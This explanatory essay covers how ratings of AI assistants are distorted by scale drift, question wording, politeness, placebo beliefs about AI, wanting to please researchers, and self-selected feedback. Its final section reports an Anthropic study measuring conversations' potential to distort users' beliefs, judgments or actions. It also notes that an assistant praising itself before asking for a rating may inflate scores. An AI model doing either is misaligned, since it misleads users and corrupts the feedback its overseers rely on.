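Suppose a user gives 1 star to the worst assistant they remember, 5 stars to the best, and spaces the rest in proportion to their quality. If the assistants they remember range in quality from 20 to 80, one at 65 gets 1 + 4 × 45 ÷ 60, or 4 stars. If the user then tries a new assistant at 95, the rating of the one at 65 drops to 1 + 4 × 45 ÷ 75, or 3.4. If they later forget the assistants below 50, so that the range becomes 50 to 95, its rating drops to 1 + 4 × 15 ÷ 45, or 2.3, although its quality is still 65.

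Listeners only partly adjusted their ratings to the range of recordings they heard. Those who heard only good recordings still gave more high ratings than low ones, so they kept some sense of absolute quality. The narrower test was also better at distinguishing good systems. Among the eleven best, 25 pairs showed a statistically significant difference, compared with two in the original test.

A system's score can also fall when listeners rate it alongside newer systems. In *Back to the Future*, Le Maguer, King and Harte (2022) had listeners rate systems from a 2013 speech contest together with modern ones. The old systems scored a point lower than they had in 2013, though Cooper and Yamagishi note that the old systems' order stayed the same. *Innovative Research Sheds Light on Limitations of Popular Evaluation Metric*, from the research centre ADAPT, describes four later experiments by the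 same researchers. The researchers concluded that the score behaves more like a relative measure, although people use it as an absolute one.

Published scores show a similar decline. Tacotron 2, a speech system, scored 4.53 in a 2018 paper, 4.20 in a 2020 study and 3.01 in a 2022 study. These tests used different listeners, sentences and training data, so changes in the systems it was compared with may explain only part of the decline.

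For AI assistants, the best evidence comes from Arena, whose visitors judge answers to their own prompts. Visitors increasingly voted "both are bad" on pairs of models that had not changed. Chen and colleagues explain this by suggesting that visitors reject both answers if the better one falls below a threshold, the standard they have in mind. If two answers are worth 60 and 50, a visitor with a threshold of 55 votes for the first. If the threshold rises to 65, the same visitor rejects both, even though they still think the first is better.

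A harsher average could also mean that more demanding people had joined the site. Chen and colleagues checked this by following 24,508 voters for at least a month each. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 percentage points a month within the same voter, and by 2.30 when the same voter judged the same pair. They identified voters by network address, so a family or an office may sometimes count as one person.

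Voters who joined later were also harsher from their first vote. For the same pair of models, the chance that a voter's first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points for each month later they joined. Later voters had probably already used better assistants elsewhere. A company therefore can't avoid the drift by surveying only new users.

The drift seems slow, since voters were no harsher after a vote in which they happened to see stronger models. This is compatible with the speech results, because those listeners heard well over a hundred recordings from a narrow range, whereas a previous Arena vote is a single experience. Chen and colleagues can't say whether voters came to expect more or became better at noticing faults, but either change would lower the score of an unchanged assistant.

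The amount of drift in star ratings is harder to estimate. The decline in Alexa Prize ratings between 2020 and 2023 fits the pattern, but the bots also changed. The Arena data end in August 2024, and "both are bad" votes can't be converted into stars. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study of how users evaluate chat assistants, leaves following the same people for 6 to 12 months to future work.

Users can also take their standard from a description of the assistant. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) found that people who had read an overstated description of their assistant's quality still rated it more favourably after three tasks than people who had read an understated one.

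### Numbers and labels

The numbers on a scale can change how people interpret its labels. In an experiment reported in *Rating Scales* (1991), Schwarz and colleagues asked German adults how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points were numbered from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose one of the six lowest, compared with 13% when they were numbered from −5 to +5. People seem to read 0 as a lack of success and −5 as outright failure, which fewer are willing to report.

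The System Hallucination Scale runs from −2 to +2, while many questionnaires about chatbots run from 1 to 5. Adding 3 converts the first range to the second, but users may not treat −2 and 1 as the same answer. If they avoid negative numbers, an assistant could get a better average on the first scale than on the second.

Cooper and Yamagishi point out that the distance between intermediate labels such as "fair" and "good" can vary between languages. A translated questionnaire can therefore produce a difference between countries even if the users are equally satisfied. To avoid this, Ji and colleagues labelled only the two ends of the scale, which leaves users to decide what the points in between mean.

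The choice between a continuous scale and one with separate points seems to matter less. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a review of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a direct comparison in which the two gave similar results, although raters preferred continuous scales. It also cites a survey in which 82 of 147 studies used Likert scales. In the 2020 anchoring experiment, 42 of the 77 workers preferred magnitude estimation and 35 preferred Likert scales, which gives little reason to choose one over the other.

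A two-point scale, such as thumbs up or down, can change which assistant ranks higher. Suppose every session with assistant A is worth 3 stars, while half the sessions with assistant B are worth 5 and half are worth 2. B has the higher average, 3.5 against 3. But if users give a thumbs-up to any session worth at least 3 stars, A gets 100% thumbs-up and B gets 50%. Thumbs feedback shows how often an assistant meets a user's minimum standard, but not how far it exceeds it, so it favours a dependable assistant over one that is sometimes excellent.

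### Agreeing with statements, and the order of questions

Many questionnaires ask users whether they agree with a statement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), for example, participants rated their own conversations on items such as "Overall, I found the AI chatbot to be helpful". Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content, raises scores on favourable items like this one.

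Mixing favourable and unfavourable statements counteracts the habit. Suppose that a user's answer to every statement is *a* points too high. After the researcher reverses the answers to the unfavourable statements, the user's average is wrong by

*a × (share of favourable statements − share of unfavourable statements)*

If people agree half a point too strongly with every statement, a questionnaire with seven favourable statements and one reverse-scored unfavourable statement gives an average that is too high by 0.5 × (7/8 − 1/8), or about 0.38. The error is zero when there are equal numbers of each, as in the System Usability Scale. *Mind the Style* (2026), an experiment comparing a friendly chatbot with a more direct one, also reverse-scored the negatively worded items in its 19-item questionnaire.

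People sometimes misread reversed statements, which introduces new errors. A user who mildly disagrees that an assistant is cumbersome should tick 2. If they misread the statement as praise and tick 4, the assistant's score drops by 5 of the 100 points on the System Usability Scale. *Mind the Style* included an item with the instruction to select "Disagree", which catches participants who aren't reading.

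There is little direct evidence on how acquiescence, the tendency to agree, affects ratings of assistants. The closest large experiment is about survey interviews. In *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026), Barari, Angbazo and colleagues assigned 1,800 people to chatbots that asked follow-up questions and categorized answers during the interview. Acquiescence slightly increased how many categories the chatbots applied wrongly. This suggests that people sometimes go along with a chatbot's mistake, but not that they overrate the chatbot afterwards.

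An evaluator can avoid the tendency to agree with statements by asking "How helpful was the assistant?", with answers from "not at all helpful" to "extremely helpful". Pairs of opposite adjectives, such as "incompetent" and "competent", also give users no statement to agree with. But it may be easier to answer from a general impression when rating adjectives than when rating a statement about something specific the assistant did.

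Morabito and colleagues had participants rate an assistant in both formats before trying it. Ratings after an overly flattering description and an overly modest one differed by 0.66 standard deviations on adjective pairs about intelligence, but by only 0.43 on statements about usefulness and ease of use. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of format, because people may also find it easier to imagine that an assistant is intelligent than that it will be useful to them.

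An earlier question can affect the answer to a later one by bringing a topic to mind. Someone who has just answered five questions about the assistant inventing facts will probably think of errors when asked how satisfied they are overall. An evaluator who wants to know what users think unprompted should ask the overall question first. Randomizing the order of the items spreads these effects across the questionnaire but doesn't remove them.

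Layout can also affect how much raters agree. In the anchoring experiment, workers given no reference agreed far less about coherence when the question had its own screen (an ICC of 0.151) than when it appeared with the readability question (0.76). Workers who saw the questions together may have let their answer on readability guide their answer on coherence. If so, part of their agreement was about readability. With 18 people in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

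### Speed, value and other nouns

People can give very different answers about how an assistant affects their work depending on which effect the question names. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about their own use of AI tools. The workers' median estimate was that AI had changed their speed by a factor of 3. For the value of their work, the median was a factor of between 1.4 and 2, depending on how the question was worded.

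METR had expected the speed figure to be higher, because AI encourages people to take on tasks that it does quickly but that matter less. Suppose an academic spends 36 hours of the week on the same work as before and 4 hours building a website that would have taken 120 hours without AI. Without AI, the week's work would have taken 156 hours, so by this measure the academic works 3.9 times as fast. But if the website adds 5% to the value of the week's work, the academic produces only 1.05 times as much value. Some developers in METR's timed trials (2026) also said they attempted different types of tasks when they had AI.

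Answers to the three value questions were also inconsistent with one another. One question asked how many months respondents would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, without AI, the team would need to hire as a replacement. A third, which METR designed to match the first, asked about fractions of value. Someone who could have produced half as much value without AI would have needed two months, so an answer of one-half to the third question should correspond to an answer of 2 to the first. The answers to these two questions differed noticeably, which surprised METR.

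People's background knowledge may also have affected their answers. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew that developers in one of METR's earlier trials had overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR leans towards thinking that this knowledge made the staff's estimates more accurate, but it could also have made them too cautious, or the staff's work could differ from other groups' work.

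The survey doesn't show how much AI changed anyone's work. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many participants came from its own networks. Seven people answered 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The difference between the speed and value answers is better supported than either figure, because the same people answered both questions.

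Evaluators of assistants face a similar problem with the word "helpful". Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it may mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Their paper is about the outside judges whose preferences companies use to train models, but users could differ in the same way. Asking the same people again wouldn't reveal these differences, because each person could keep their own interpretation and give the same answer both times.

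Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested the effect of question wording. Participants chose between two routes a vehicle took across a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?", another "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and a third "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

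Asking which outcome was better and asking which decision was better can produce different answers. Winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket may still have been a poor decision. On the grid, one vehicle might collect more points in the part shown, while another makes the best possible moves.

The wording had a small effect. The question about immediate outcomes made people's choices fit the points collected significantly better than the neutral question did. The question about decision-making also moved choices in the intended direction, but not significantly. In a follow-up where the grid had tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, neither new wording had a significant intended effect. One, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly shifted choices towards good decision-making, which the researchers had not intended.

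Instructions seem to have a stronger effect. In another experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught people to judge routes either by points or by the quality of the decisions, and both kinds of training clearly changed their choices. However, only nine or ten people were assigned to each wording or type of training. They were also judging simple routes as outsiders, so the size of the effect may be quite different when people rate an assistant's answers to their own questions.

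A direct test of wording for AI assistants would be to ask a random half of users whether a session was helpful and the other half whether they were satisfied. Recent studies tend to ask every user both questions. *Mind the Style* includes the items "I was satisfied with the conversation" and "NAVI helped me solve the task effectively", where NAVI is the chatbot. Researchers can then see whether the two answers differ, but answering one question may influence the answer to the other.

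Until somebody runs that test, it is safer to avoid broad words where a narrower question will do. "Did you finish what you came to do?" leaves less room for interpretation than "Was the assistant helpful?" A company that wants to know about tone can ask about it separately.

### What stays comparable

A company can still compare two assistants' scores if it randomly assigns users to them during the same weeks and gives everyone the same form, because whatever the form adds to both scores cancels out.

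Comparing scores from different periods takes an extra step, because users' standards may have moved. The company can keep an old assistant unchanged and have some users rate it in each period. In this invented example, a new version appears to be worse than the old one:

| | June | December |
|---|---|---|
| Company's main assistant | 4.1 (old version) | 3.9 (new version) |
| Unchanged assistant | 3.8 | 3.4 |
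| Difference | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The main assistant's score fell by 0.2 stars, but the unchanged assistant's fell by 0.4. Relative to the unchanged assistant, the new version is 0.2 stars better than the old one. Chen and colleagues made a similar correction to the Arena votes. They used other models to estimate each month's drift and subtracted it, which cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

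This works only if the drift affects both assistants about equally. In the speech tests, the lowest-ranked systems lost the most when the competition improved, and some of the best gained slightly. An obviously outdated assistant might therefore lose more stars than a good one, which would make the new version look better than it is. Several unchanged assistants of different quality would give a safer estimate. However, Cooper and Yamagishi cite tests in which scores shifted with the mix of good and bad samples despite fixed reference recordings.

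Rising user standards are much harder to correct for when the target is a fixed rating. Amazon's goal of 4 out of 5 would have become harder to reach each year if users' standards rose, even if every bot stayed just as good. A company that wants a fixed target is better off defining it by something other than stars, such as the share of users who finish a task.

When a company changes its rating form, it can give the old and new versions to random halves of its users for a few weeks. If an assistant averages 4.2 on the old form and 3.9 on the new one, the new form lowers its score by 0.3, and the company can adjust for that when comparing new scores with earlier ones. It should check several assistants, because the shift may differ between them.

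No such adjustment can turn a measure of one construct into a measure of another. Dividing everyone's answer about speed by 1.5 would bring METR's median of 3 down to 2, the top of the range for value. But it would still give the wrong estimate of value for the academic with the website, whose work became 3.9 times as fast but hardly more valuable, and for a colleague who used the time saved to finish an important paper.

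## Politeness, expectation and the wish to please the researcher

Even on a well-designed form, a user may give 4 stars to a session worth only 3. They may be polite to the assistant, as a diner might tell the waiter that a mediocre meal was lovely. They may expect AI to help and see an improvement that isn't there. In a study, they may also work out which result the researcher wants and try to provide it.

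Politeness, expectation and the wish to please the researcher need different remedies. Politeness depends on who is asking, so people may answer more frankly if someone else asks. Participants who want to help the researcher can do so only if they know which answer would help. But someone who believes the AI improved their work will say so to anyone, even anonymously.

### Politeness to a machine

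When a cook says the soup turned out well and asks a guest's opinion, the polite answer is to agree, though the guest may be more candid with someone else. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people are polite to computers in the same way.

In one experiment, experienced computer users listened to a lesson from a computer that spoke aloud, and then they took a test. The computer commented on their performance and praised its own. Participants then answered 21 questions about how well the computer had done, a third of them on the same computer, a third on another computer across the room, and a third on paper. Those who answered on the same computer rated it significantly higher than the others did. A second experiment, with text instead of speech, gave the same pattern. Participants firmly denied that they had been polite to a machine.

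*Media Equation Revisited* describes a similar experiment with Max, an animated character that can hold a conversation. 63 people talked to Max for ten minutes and then rated it. Some answered questions from Max, some filled in a paper form while facing Max, and some did so in another room. Ratings were higher when Max asked the questions than when people filled in the form in front of it, so being asked by Max had an effect beyond its presence. The researchers also ruled out that people were sparing the programmer's feelings.

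The original result may no longer hold for ordinary computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment as closely as possible and found no effect. CASA stands for "computers are social actors", the theory that people treat computers according to the social rules they use with each other. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may apply only to technology that is still new to people. If so, users might be polite to AI assistants at first and become blunter as they get used to them.

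Other researchers also doubt that people treat machines as they treat each other. *One size fits all?* adapted a test of considerate behaviour for use with robots, and participants did not treat the robots as they treat other people. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* argues that human-like behaviour makes social responses to a machine more likely, but that people may gradually develop separate habits for dealing with machines. AI assistants use language, respond to what the user says and often take on a human role such as tutor, all features that Nass expected to bring out politeness. Results from desktop computers, whether or not they showed politeness, are therefore a poor guide to how polite people are to assistants.

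People may also show courtesy in their behaviour but not in their ratings. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007), in *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, gave 40 students a mock job interview over an audio link. All the students heard the same recorded voice, but half believed it was a person and half an artificially intelligent program. Students smiled more at the supposed person and did more to fill silences, yet the two groups rated their interviewers about equally. The experimenter handed out the rating form, so students had no need to be polite to the interviewer on it. With only 20 students in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference. Students who were told they had got the job, an outcome the researchers had fixed in advance, did rate the interviewer as more likeable and more expert.

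An assistant that ends a chat with "I'm glad I could help! How would you rate me?" nearly recreates the 1999 experiment, because it praises its own work and then asks about it. A separate rating panel avoids this. Claude Code's question, "How is Claude doing this session?", refers to the assistant in the third person but appears inside the same program. Alexa Prize users heard the rating request from the device they had just been talking to.

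A company could measure the effect of politeness on ratings by having the assistant ask a random half of users for a rating and showing the rest a plain on-screen rating panel. If the first group's average was 4.4 stars and the second's was 4.2, the way of asking would account for the 0.2-star difference. Politeness would distort a comparison of two assistants if one was so warm that users felt rude giving it a low rating.

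### Expecting the AI to help

In drug trials, some patients get a pill with no active ingredient, because people often feel better just from expecting a treatment to work. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, looked for a similar placebo effect with AI. Participants rearranged jumbled letters into words, and some believed that an AI was adjusting the difficulty to help them, but there was no AI and nothing adjusted the difficulty.

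The first experiment compared three groups, with 255 people in the analysis. The control group expected no adjustment, and the second group expected the puzzles to adapt to their errors. The third expected an AI to read their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and choose puzzles accordingly. Both groups that expected adjustment were more inclined than the control group to say the puzzles had adapted. But only the group that expected the puzzles to adapt to their errors rated its own performance significantly higher than the control group did, both before and after the puzzles. The three groups solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 68% and 71%.

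In the second experiment, 75 people each did 40 puzzles with the supposed webcam AI and 40 without it, in varying order. They expected to solve about three more with the AI, but solved almost the same number either way. Even after finishing both sets, they rated their performance with the AI higher than their performance without it.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do the same*, tested whether a discouraging description would remove the effect. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and said which of two letters it was. They did this 200 times with a supposed AI switched on and 200 times with it off. They were told that the AI used electrodes on their fingers to adapt the pace to their stress, but the pace was random. Of the 64 people in the analysis, 31 read that the system was reliable and had improved earlier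 users' performance. The other 33 read that it was unreliable and had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed.

Both groups expected to do better with the AI and still believed afterwards that they had. The table compares these beliefs with actual performance. The letter estimates combine the answers given before and after the task. The actual letter scores leave out six people who did not do the task properly.

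| Experiment | Measure | With sham AI | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word puzzles (Kosch and colleagues) | Expected to solve, out of 40 | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| | Actually solved | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Letters (Kloft and colleagues) | Estimated correct, out of 200 | 142 | 130 |
| | Actually correct | 180 | 179 |

People in the letter experiment were also about 7 milliseconds faster with the sham AI. Belief in the AI may therefore have improved their performance slightly, but much less than they thought.

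Kloft and colleagues looked for the reason in an online follow-up, in which 90 people read the negative description and predicted how they would do. Forty-six had to answer questions about the description correctly before continuing, while the other 44 could continue whatever they answered. The unchecked group expected about 20 more correct answers out of 200 with the AI. The checked group expected about three more, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Careless reading therefore explains part of the optimism, but even the checked group expected the AI to make them faster and improve their performance overall.

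Much of the rest seems to come from what people already believed about AI. When asked to explain their predictions, participants most often described AI as a helper that would make the task easier. One reasoned that the AI was programmed for the task and they were not. Participants predicted that the AI would get in the way in only 13 of the 180 explanations. A few sentences about one unreliable system did little to change these general beliefs.

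The descriptions may still have had a small effect that the laboratory experiment could not detect. After the task, people who had read the positive description rated the AI slightly higher on average on every item about it, but the difference was statistically clear only for whether it had made the task easier. Such an effect would fit Morabito and colleagues' finding that an overstated description raised ratings of a real assistant.

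Participants in the letter experiment also filled in the System Usability Scale for the AI that did not exist. The AI's average score was 65 after the negative description and 68 after the positive one, which is about average for real systems. A new AI feature that scores 68 may therefore have contributed nothing. Answers also depended on what was asked. When participants were asked directly whether the system had improved their performance, their average answer was close to neutral, even though they estimated higher scores for themselves with it.

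High expectations can also lower ratings. Kosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw favourable ratings of a computer game before playing it. Those ratings raised players' own scores if the game lived up to them, but disappointed players judged it more harshly. Johnston and colleagues similarly attribute the lower Alexa Prize scores in 2023 to language models having raised users' expectations. Overselling an assistant may therefore raise satisfied users' scores but lower those of disappointed users.

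### Giving the researcher a good result

Demand characteristics are cues that show participants which answer a researcher hopes for. The psychologist Martin Orne introduced the term in 1959 and developed the idea in a 1962 article. He saw participants as having a stake in the experiment and often wanting it to succeed. They pick up cues from the instructions, the procedure and the experimenter's manner, and try to be good subjects by behaving as the hypothesis predicts. Some do the opposite because they resent the experimenter. *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article* compares the danger of demand characteristics to that of contaminated Petri dishes, which can lead a biologist to the wrong conclusion.

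In *Yours is Better!* (2012), Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured how much people favor a product they believe is the interviewer's, using 450 short interviews with men in Bangalore, India. In the first experiment, 200 rickshaw drivers and students watched the same music video on two identical phones. The interviewer said that one phone used her new video player and asked which video looked better. Of the 200 men, 103 chose the video on her phone, 41 chose the other and 56 saw no difference.

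The bias was largest when a white foreign researcher interviewed drivers through a translator. Of those drivers, 35 chose her phone and 7 chose the other. When a local researcher interviewed drivers, 19 chose the researcher's phone and 9 chose the other.

In the second experiment, the interviewer's phone showed a visibly blurred and jerky version of the video. Each row covers 50 people. In the rows marked "nobody", the interviewer did not link herself to either phone.

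| Participants | Who claimed the worse video | Chose the worse video | Chose the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | Local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
| Drivers | Foreign interviewer | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | Nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | Foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

More than half of the drivers told the foreign researcher that the video on her player was better, although it was plainly worse. Expectation may have contributed, since people may assume that a new player improves the picture. But both interviewers used the same words to say the player was theirs, and the drivers' answers still depended on who was asking. That suggests the drivers wanted to please the foreign researcher, though her player may also have seemed more advanced because she was foreign. The difference may not be the same size elsewhere,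 because there was only one interviewer of each kind and the foreign one always had a second person with her when she spoke to drivers.

The experiment is also evidence that comparisons don't solve the problems of ratings. These men chose between two things they had just seen, with no scale to interpret, and many still favoured the interviewer's. The wish to please can also affect behaviour. Dell and colleagues cite field research by Brown and others, whose participants changed how they used a system partly to give the researchers good data. A tester who knows that a company hopes people will return to its assistant every day may do so for that reason.

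Expectations can bias ratings even without an interviewer. In *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments*, Iarygina, Hornbæk and Mottelson (2024) led people to believe that they were testing a keyboard based on research. This belief improved both their typing performance and their ratings of the experience, so an outcome measure such as typing performance would have been misleading too.

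The same researchers ran a thought experiment about a virtual-reality illusion in which people feel that an artificial body is their own. Participants who had not experienced the illusion still gave the answers that the hypothesis predicted. Evaluators of AI assistants could run a similar check by describing their study to people who have never used either assistant and asking them to fill in the questionnaire as they imagine a participant would. If these people also rate the new version half a star higher, real participants could have produced that difference by guessing.

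### When revealing the hypothesis changes nothing

Much larger experiments suggest that online participants do little to give researchers the results they want. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people. In one, respondents read a news article about a white supremacist group that wanted to hold a rally. Some read a version that stressed the group's right to hold it, and the researchers compared their answers with those of the other respondents.

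Mummolo and Peterson also told randomly chosen respondents about the purpose of the experiments. Some got only a hint and others an explicit hypothesis, and in one version different groups read opposite predictions. On average, this information did not change the difference between the experimental groups. When respondents could also earn money by answering as the researchers expected, the difference sometimes changed, but not detectably across all the experiments combined.

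Economists have found that participants' beliefs about what researchers want have modest effects on their behavior. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) changed those beliefs in 11 standard tasks. The limits they calculated for the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations. If star ratings responded in the same way, the effect would be about 0.2 stars in the Alexa Prize, where ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5. That is small compared with the differences between individual users, but twice as large as a 0.1-star gap between two assistants.

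Participants may also have ignored the information. *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019), a post on a statistics blog, raises this possibility in discussing how noisy online surveys are. Experiments with sham AI make it plausible, since about a fifth of participants in the first word-puzzle experiment could not correctly answer three questions about the instructions. Participants who haven't read a hypothesis can't try to confirm it, but their ratings are of little use for other reasons.

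*Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026) draws on a framework in which participants comply with a researcher's hypothesis only if they are aware of it, want to support it and know how to do so. Mummolo and Peterson told respondents the hypothesis and often made it obvious how to support it, so their respondents probably lacked either attention or the wish to help. When an interviewer says "my new player" and waits for an answer, it is hard to ignore the cue and awkward to disappoint her.

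The reassuring result therefore applies best to an online study in which each person tries one unnamed assistant, fills in the form alone and has no contact with its makers. It applies less well when a developer watches the session, or when participants try an old tool and then the researchers' new one. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) had four people use a language model both unaided and with a tool that the researchers had built to help people write prompts. All four rated the results with the tool higher on every measure of quality. They almost certainly knew which sessions involved the tool, so their ratings may include some goodwill. Sankar and colleagues present the study as exploratory.

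The result also concerns differences between groups, not average scores. A wish to please the researcher that raised every rating equally could therefore still push an assistant's average score above a fixed target.

### Safeguards

No single precaution deals with politeness, expectation and compliance at once.

| Safeguard | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Blinding: users don't know which assistant or version they have | Different expectations of the versions, and favour towards the researcher's own | Politeness, and a general belief that AI helps |
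| A neutral asker, with no link to the assistant or its maker | Politeness to the assistant, and pressure to please its maker | Sincere but mistaken beliefs about how much it helped |
| A sham control: some users get a version without the feature but believe they have it | The part of the score that comes from believing in the feature | Politeness, if users are more polite to one version |

Blinding is the easiest of these for a company to use, and both the Alexa Prize and Arena relied on it. It fails if users recognise an assistant by its style. Evaluators can check for this by asking users at the end which version they think they used. If blinding worked and the two versions were equally common, about half of the guesses should be right.

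For an asker to be neutral, respondents have to see them as independent. A survey page with the company's logo may not seem independent, and a local interviewer reduced the bias among Bangalore's rickshaw drivers but did not remove it. Asking about events may also help. Dell and colleagues cite research in Indonesian health centres, where patients were reluctant to criticise their care to government workers. Questions about what had happened seemed likely to be more useful there than requests for opinions. For an assistant, this means asking users "Did you have to correct a mistake?" as well as "How satisfied were you?"

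Sham controls work best for a single feature. A company could tell two randomly assigned groups that their assistant remembers earlier conversations, but switch the memory on for only one. The difference in ratings would show what the memory itself added. A sham version of a whole assistant is harder to make, because users soon notice if it can't answer questions.

For a new version, evaluators can vary the description separately from the assistant. They randomly divide users of each version and tell half of them that it is old and half that it is new. In this invented example, the cells show average stars:

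| | Users believe it is old | Users believe it is new |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| New version | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The label adds 0.4 stars and the new model adds 0.1. A company that announced the new version and compared ratings before and after would see a rise from 3.6 to 4.1 and might credit it all to the model. Separating the two effects this way requires deceiving some users. Kosch and colleagues explained the deception to their participants afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

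Researchers can make it harder for participants to give the answers they think are wanted by describing a study's purpose only broadly and showing each person only one version. Tabach did both in an experiment on how people write with an AI chatbot, and asked "What do you think this study was about?" at the end, so that the question couldn't affect earlier answers. Nobody guessed the real purpose. When some participants do guess, researchers can check whether the result holds without them.

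## Who leaves a rating, and when

Most conversations with AI assistants never get a rating, and the people who give ratings may differ from those who don't. Neutral wording and blinding can't solve this problem, because the missing users gave no answer.

### How many people respond

Few people use optional rating buttons. Programmers using the chat tool in *Reading Between the Lines* gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only about 2% of their conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023) reports a higher rate for BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta. Between August and November 2022, 19% of its conversations contained at least one such rating. That figure covers only users who had agreed to share their data, and they may have been more inclined than others to give feedback.

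Many people also ignore a direct request. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) examines a customer-service chat in which 16.2% of customers answered the satisfaction survey. Alexa Prize users heard a spoken request for a rating but rated fewer than half of their conversations, according to *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018).

A minority of users may supply most of the ratings. BlenderBot's users rated 4.8% of its messages, and conversations with any ratings averaged about three. Of 526 people surveyed for *Constraining Participation* (2024), 115 said they gave ChatGPT a thumbs-up or thumbs-down most or every time they used it. The share among all users may be smaller, because people who agree to answer questions about feedback probably give more of it than most.

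Ratings can be accurate even if few users respond, as long as those who do are a random sample. A random 2% of a million conversations would yield 20,000 ratings, enough to estimate the share of satisfied users to within about half a percentage point. But users decide for themselves whether to respond, and the ratings don't show what the others thought. Suppose that 80% of the customers who answered the customer-service survey were satisfied. Those satisfied respondents would make up only 13% of all customers. The share of all customers who were satisfied could be anywhere from 13%, if everyone who ignored the survey was dissatisfied, to 97%, if they were all satisfied. Neither extreme is likely, but more ratings from the same kind of people would not narrow the range.

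### When unhappy users speak up more

*Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* describes how very satisfied and very dissatisfied customers tend to respond more than those in between. If these two groups respond at different rates, the ratings can misrepresent how many people are satisfied. In an invented example, assistants A and B each satisfy 8,000 of their 10,000 users, but B's unhappy users are four times as likely as A's to leave a rating. If satisfied users of both assistants respond at the same rate, B will have a lower share of positive ratings than A.

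| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Thumbs-up from satisfied users | 160 (2%) | 160 (2%) |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs-down from dissatisfied users | 40 (2%) | 160 (8%) |
| **Thumbs-up as a share of all thumbs** | **80%** | **50%** |

B might get more complaints simply because it shows the buttons more prominently when a user asks for a new answer. In terms of odds, the distortion is

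*observed odds of a thumbs-up = true odds × (response rate of satisfied users ÷ response rate of dissatisfied users)*

B has 8,000 happy users and 2,000 unhappy ones, so the true odds are 4. Only 2% of the happy users leave a rating, compared with 8% of the unhappy ones, so the observed odds are 4 × 0.25, or 1. The error can also favour an assistant. If half of the unhappy users who give A a thumbs-down just closed the window instead, A's share of thumbs-up ratings would rise from 80% to 89%.

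BlenderBot's data show signs of the same imbalance. Users gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its messages and a thumbs-down to 2.2%, so 54% of the ratings were favourable. Yet crowdworkers who read a sample of the unrated messages judged most of them to be good. Users were probably more likely to report a bad message than to praise a good one, though they may also have had higher standards than the crowdworkers. The ratings were still informative about individual messages, since the crowdworkers judged liked messages to be good more often than other messages, and disliked ones much less often.

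People who choose to use an optional feature can also differ from other users. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (Papangelis, Chartier and colleagues, 2022) describes a conversational agent that offered users an optional story, designed to learn about their personalities. Users who chose to hear the story tended to rate the conversation higher. They may already have been enjoying the conversation more, or the story may have improved it. A company that surveyed only users who had tried an optional feature would face the same uncertainty.

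### When the raters change

Selection matters less for a trend if the same kinds of people respond throughout, because it then distorts the start and the end equally. Anthropic could not assume this when it studied "disempowerment potential", its term for the risk that a conversation will distort a user's beliefs, judgments or actions. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk in conversations on which users had given feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

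Sharma and colleagues do not conclude that the new models were to blame, although the timing might suggest it. People who give feedback are a self-selected subset of users, and the researchers warn that this group may have changed over the period. Users may also have come to trust AI more.

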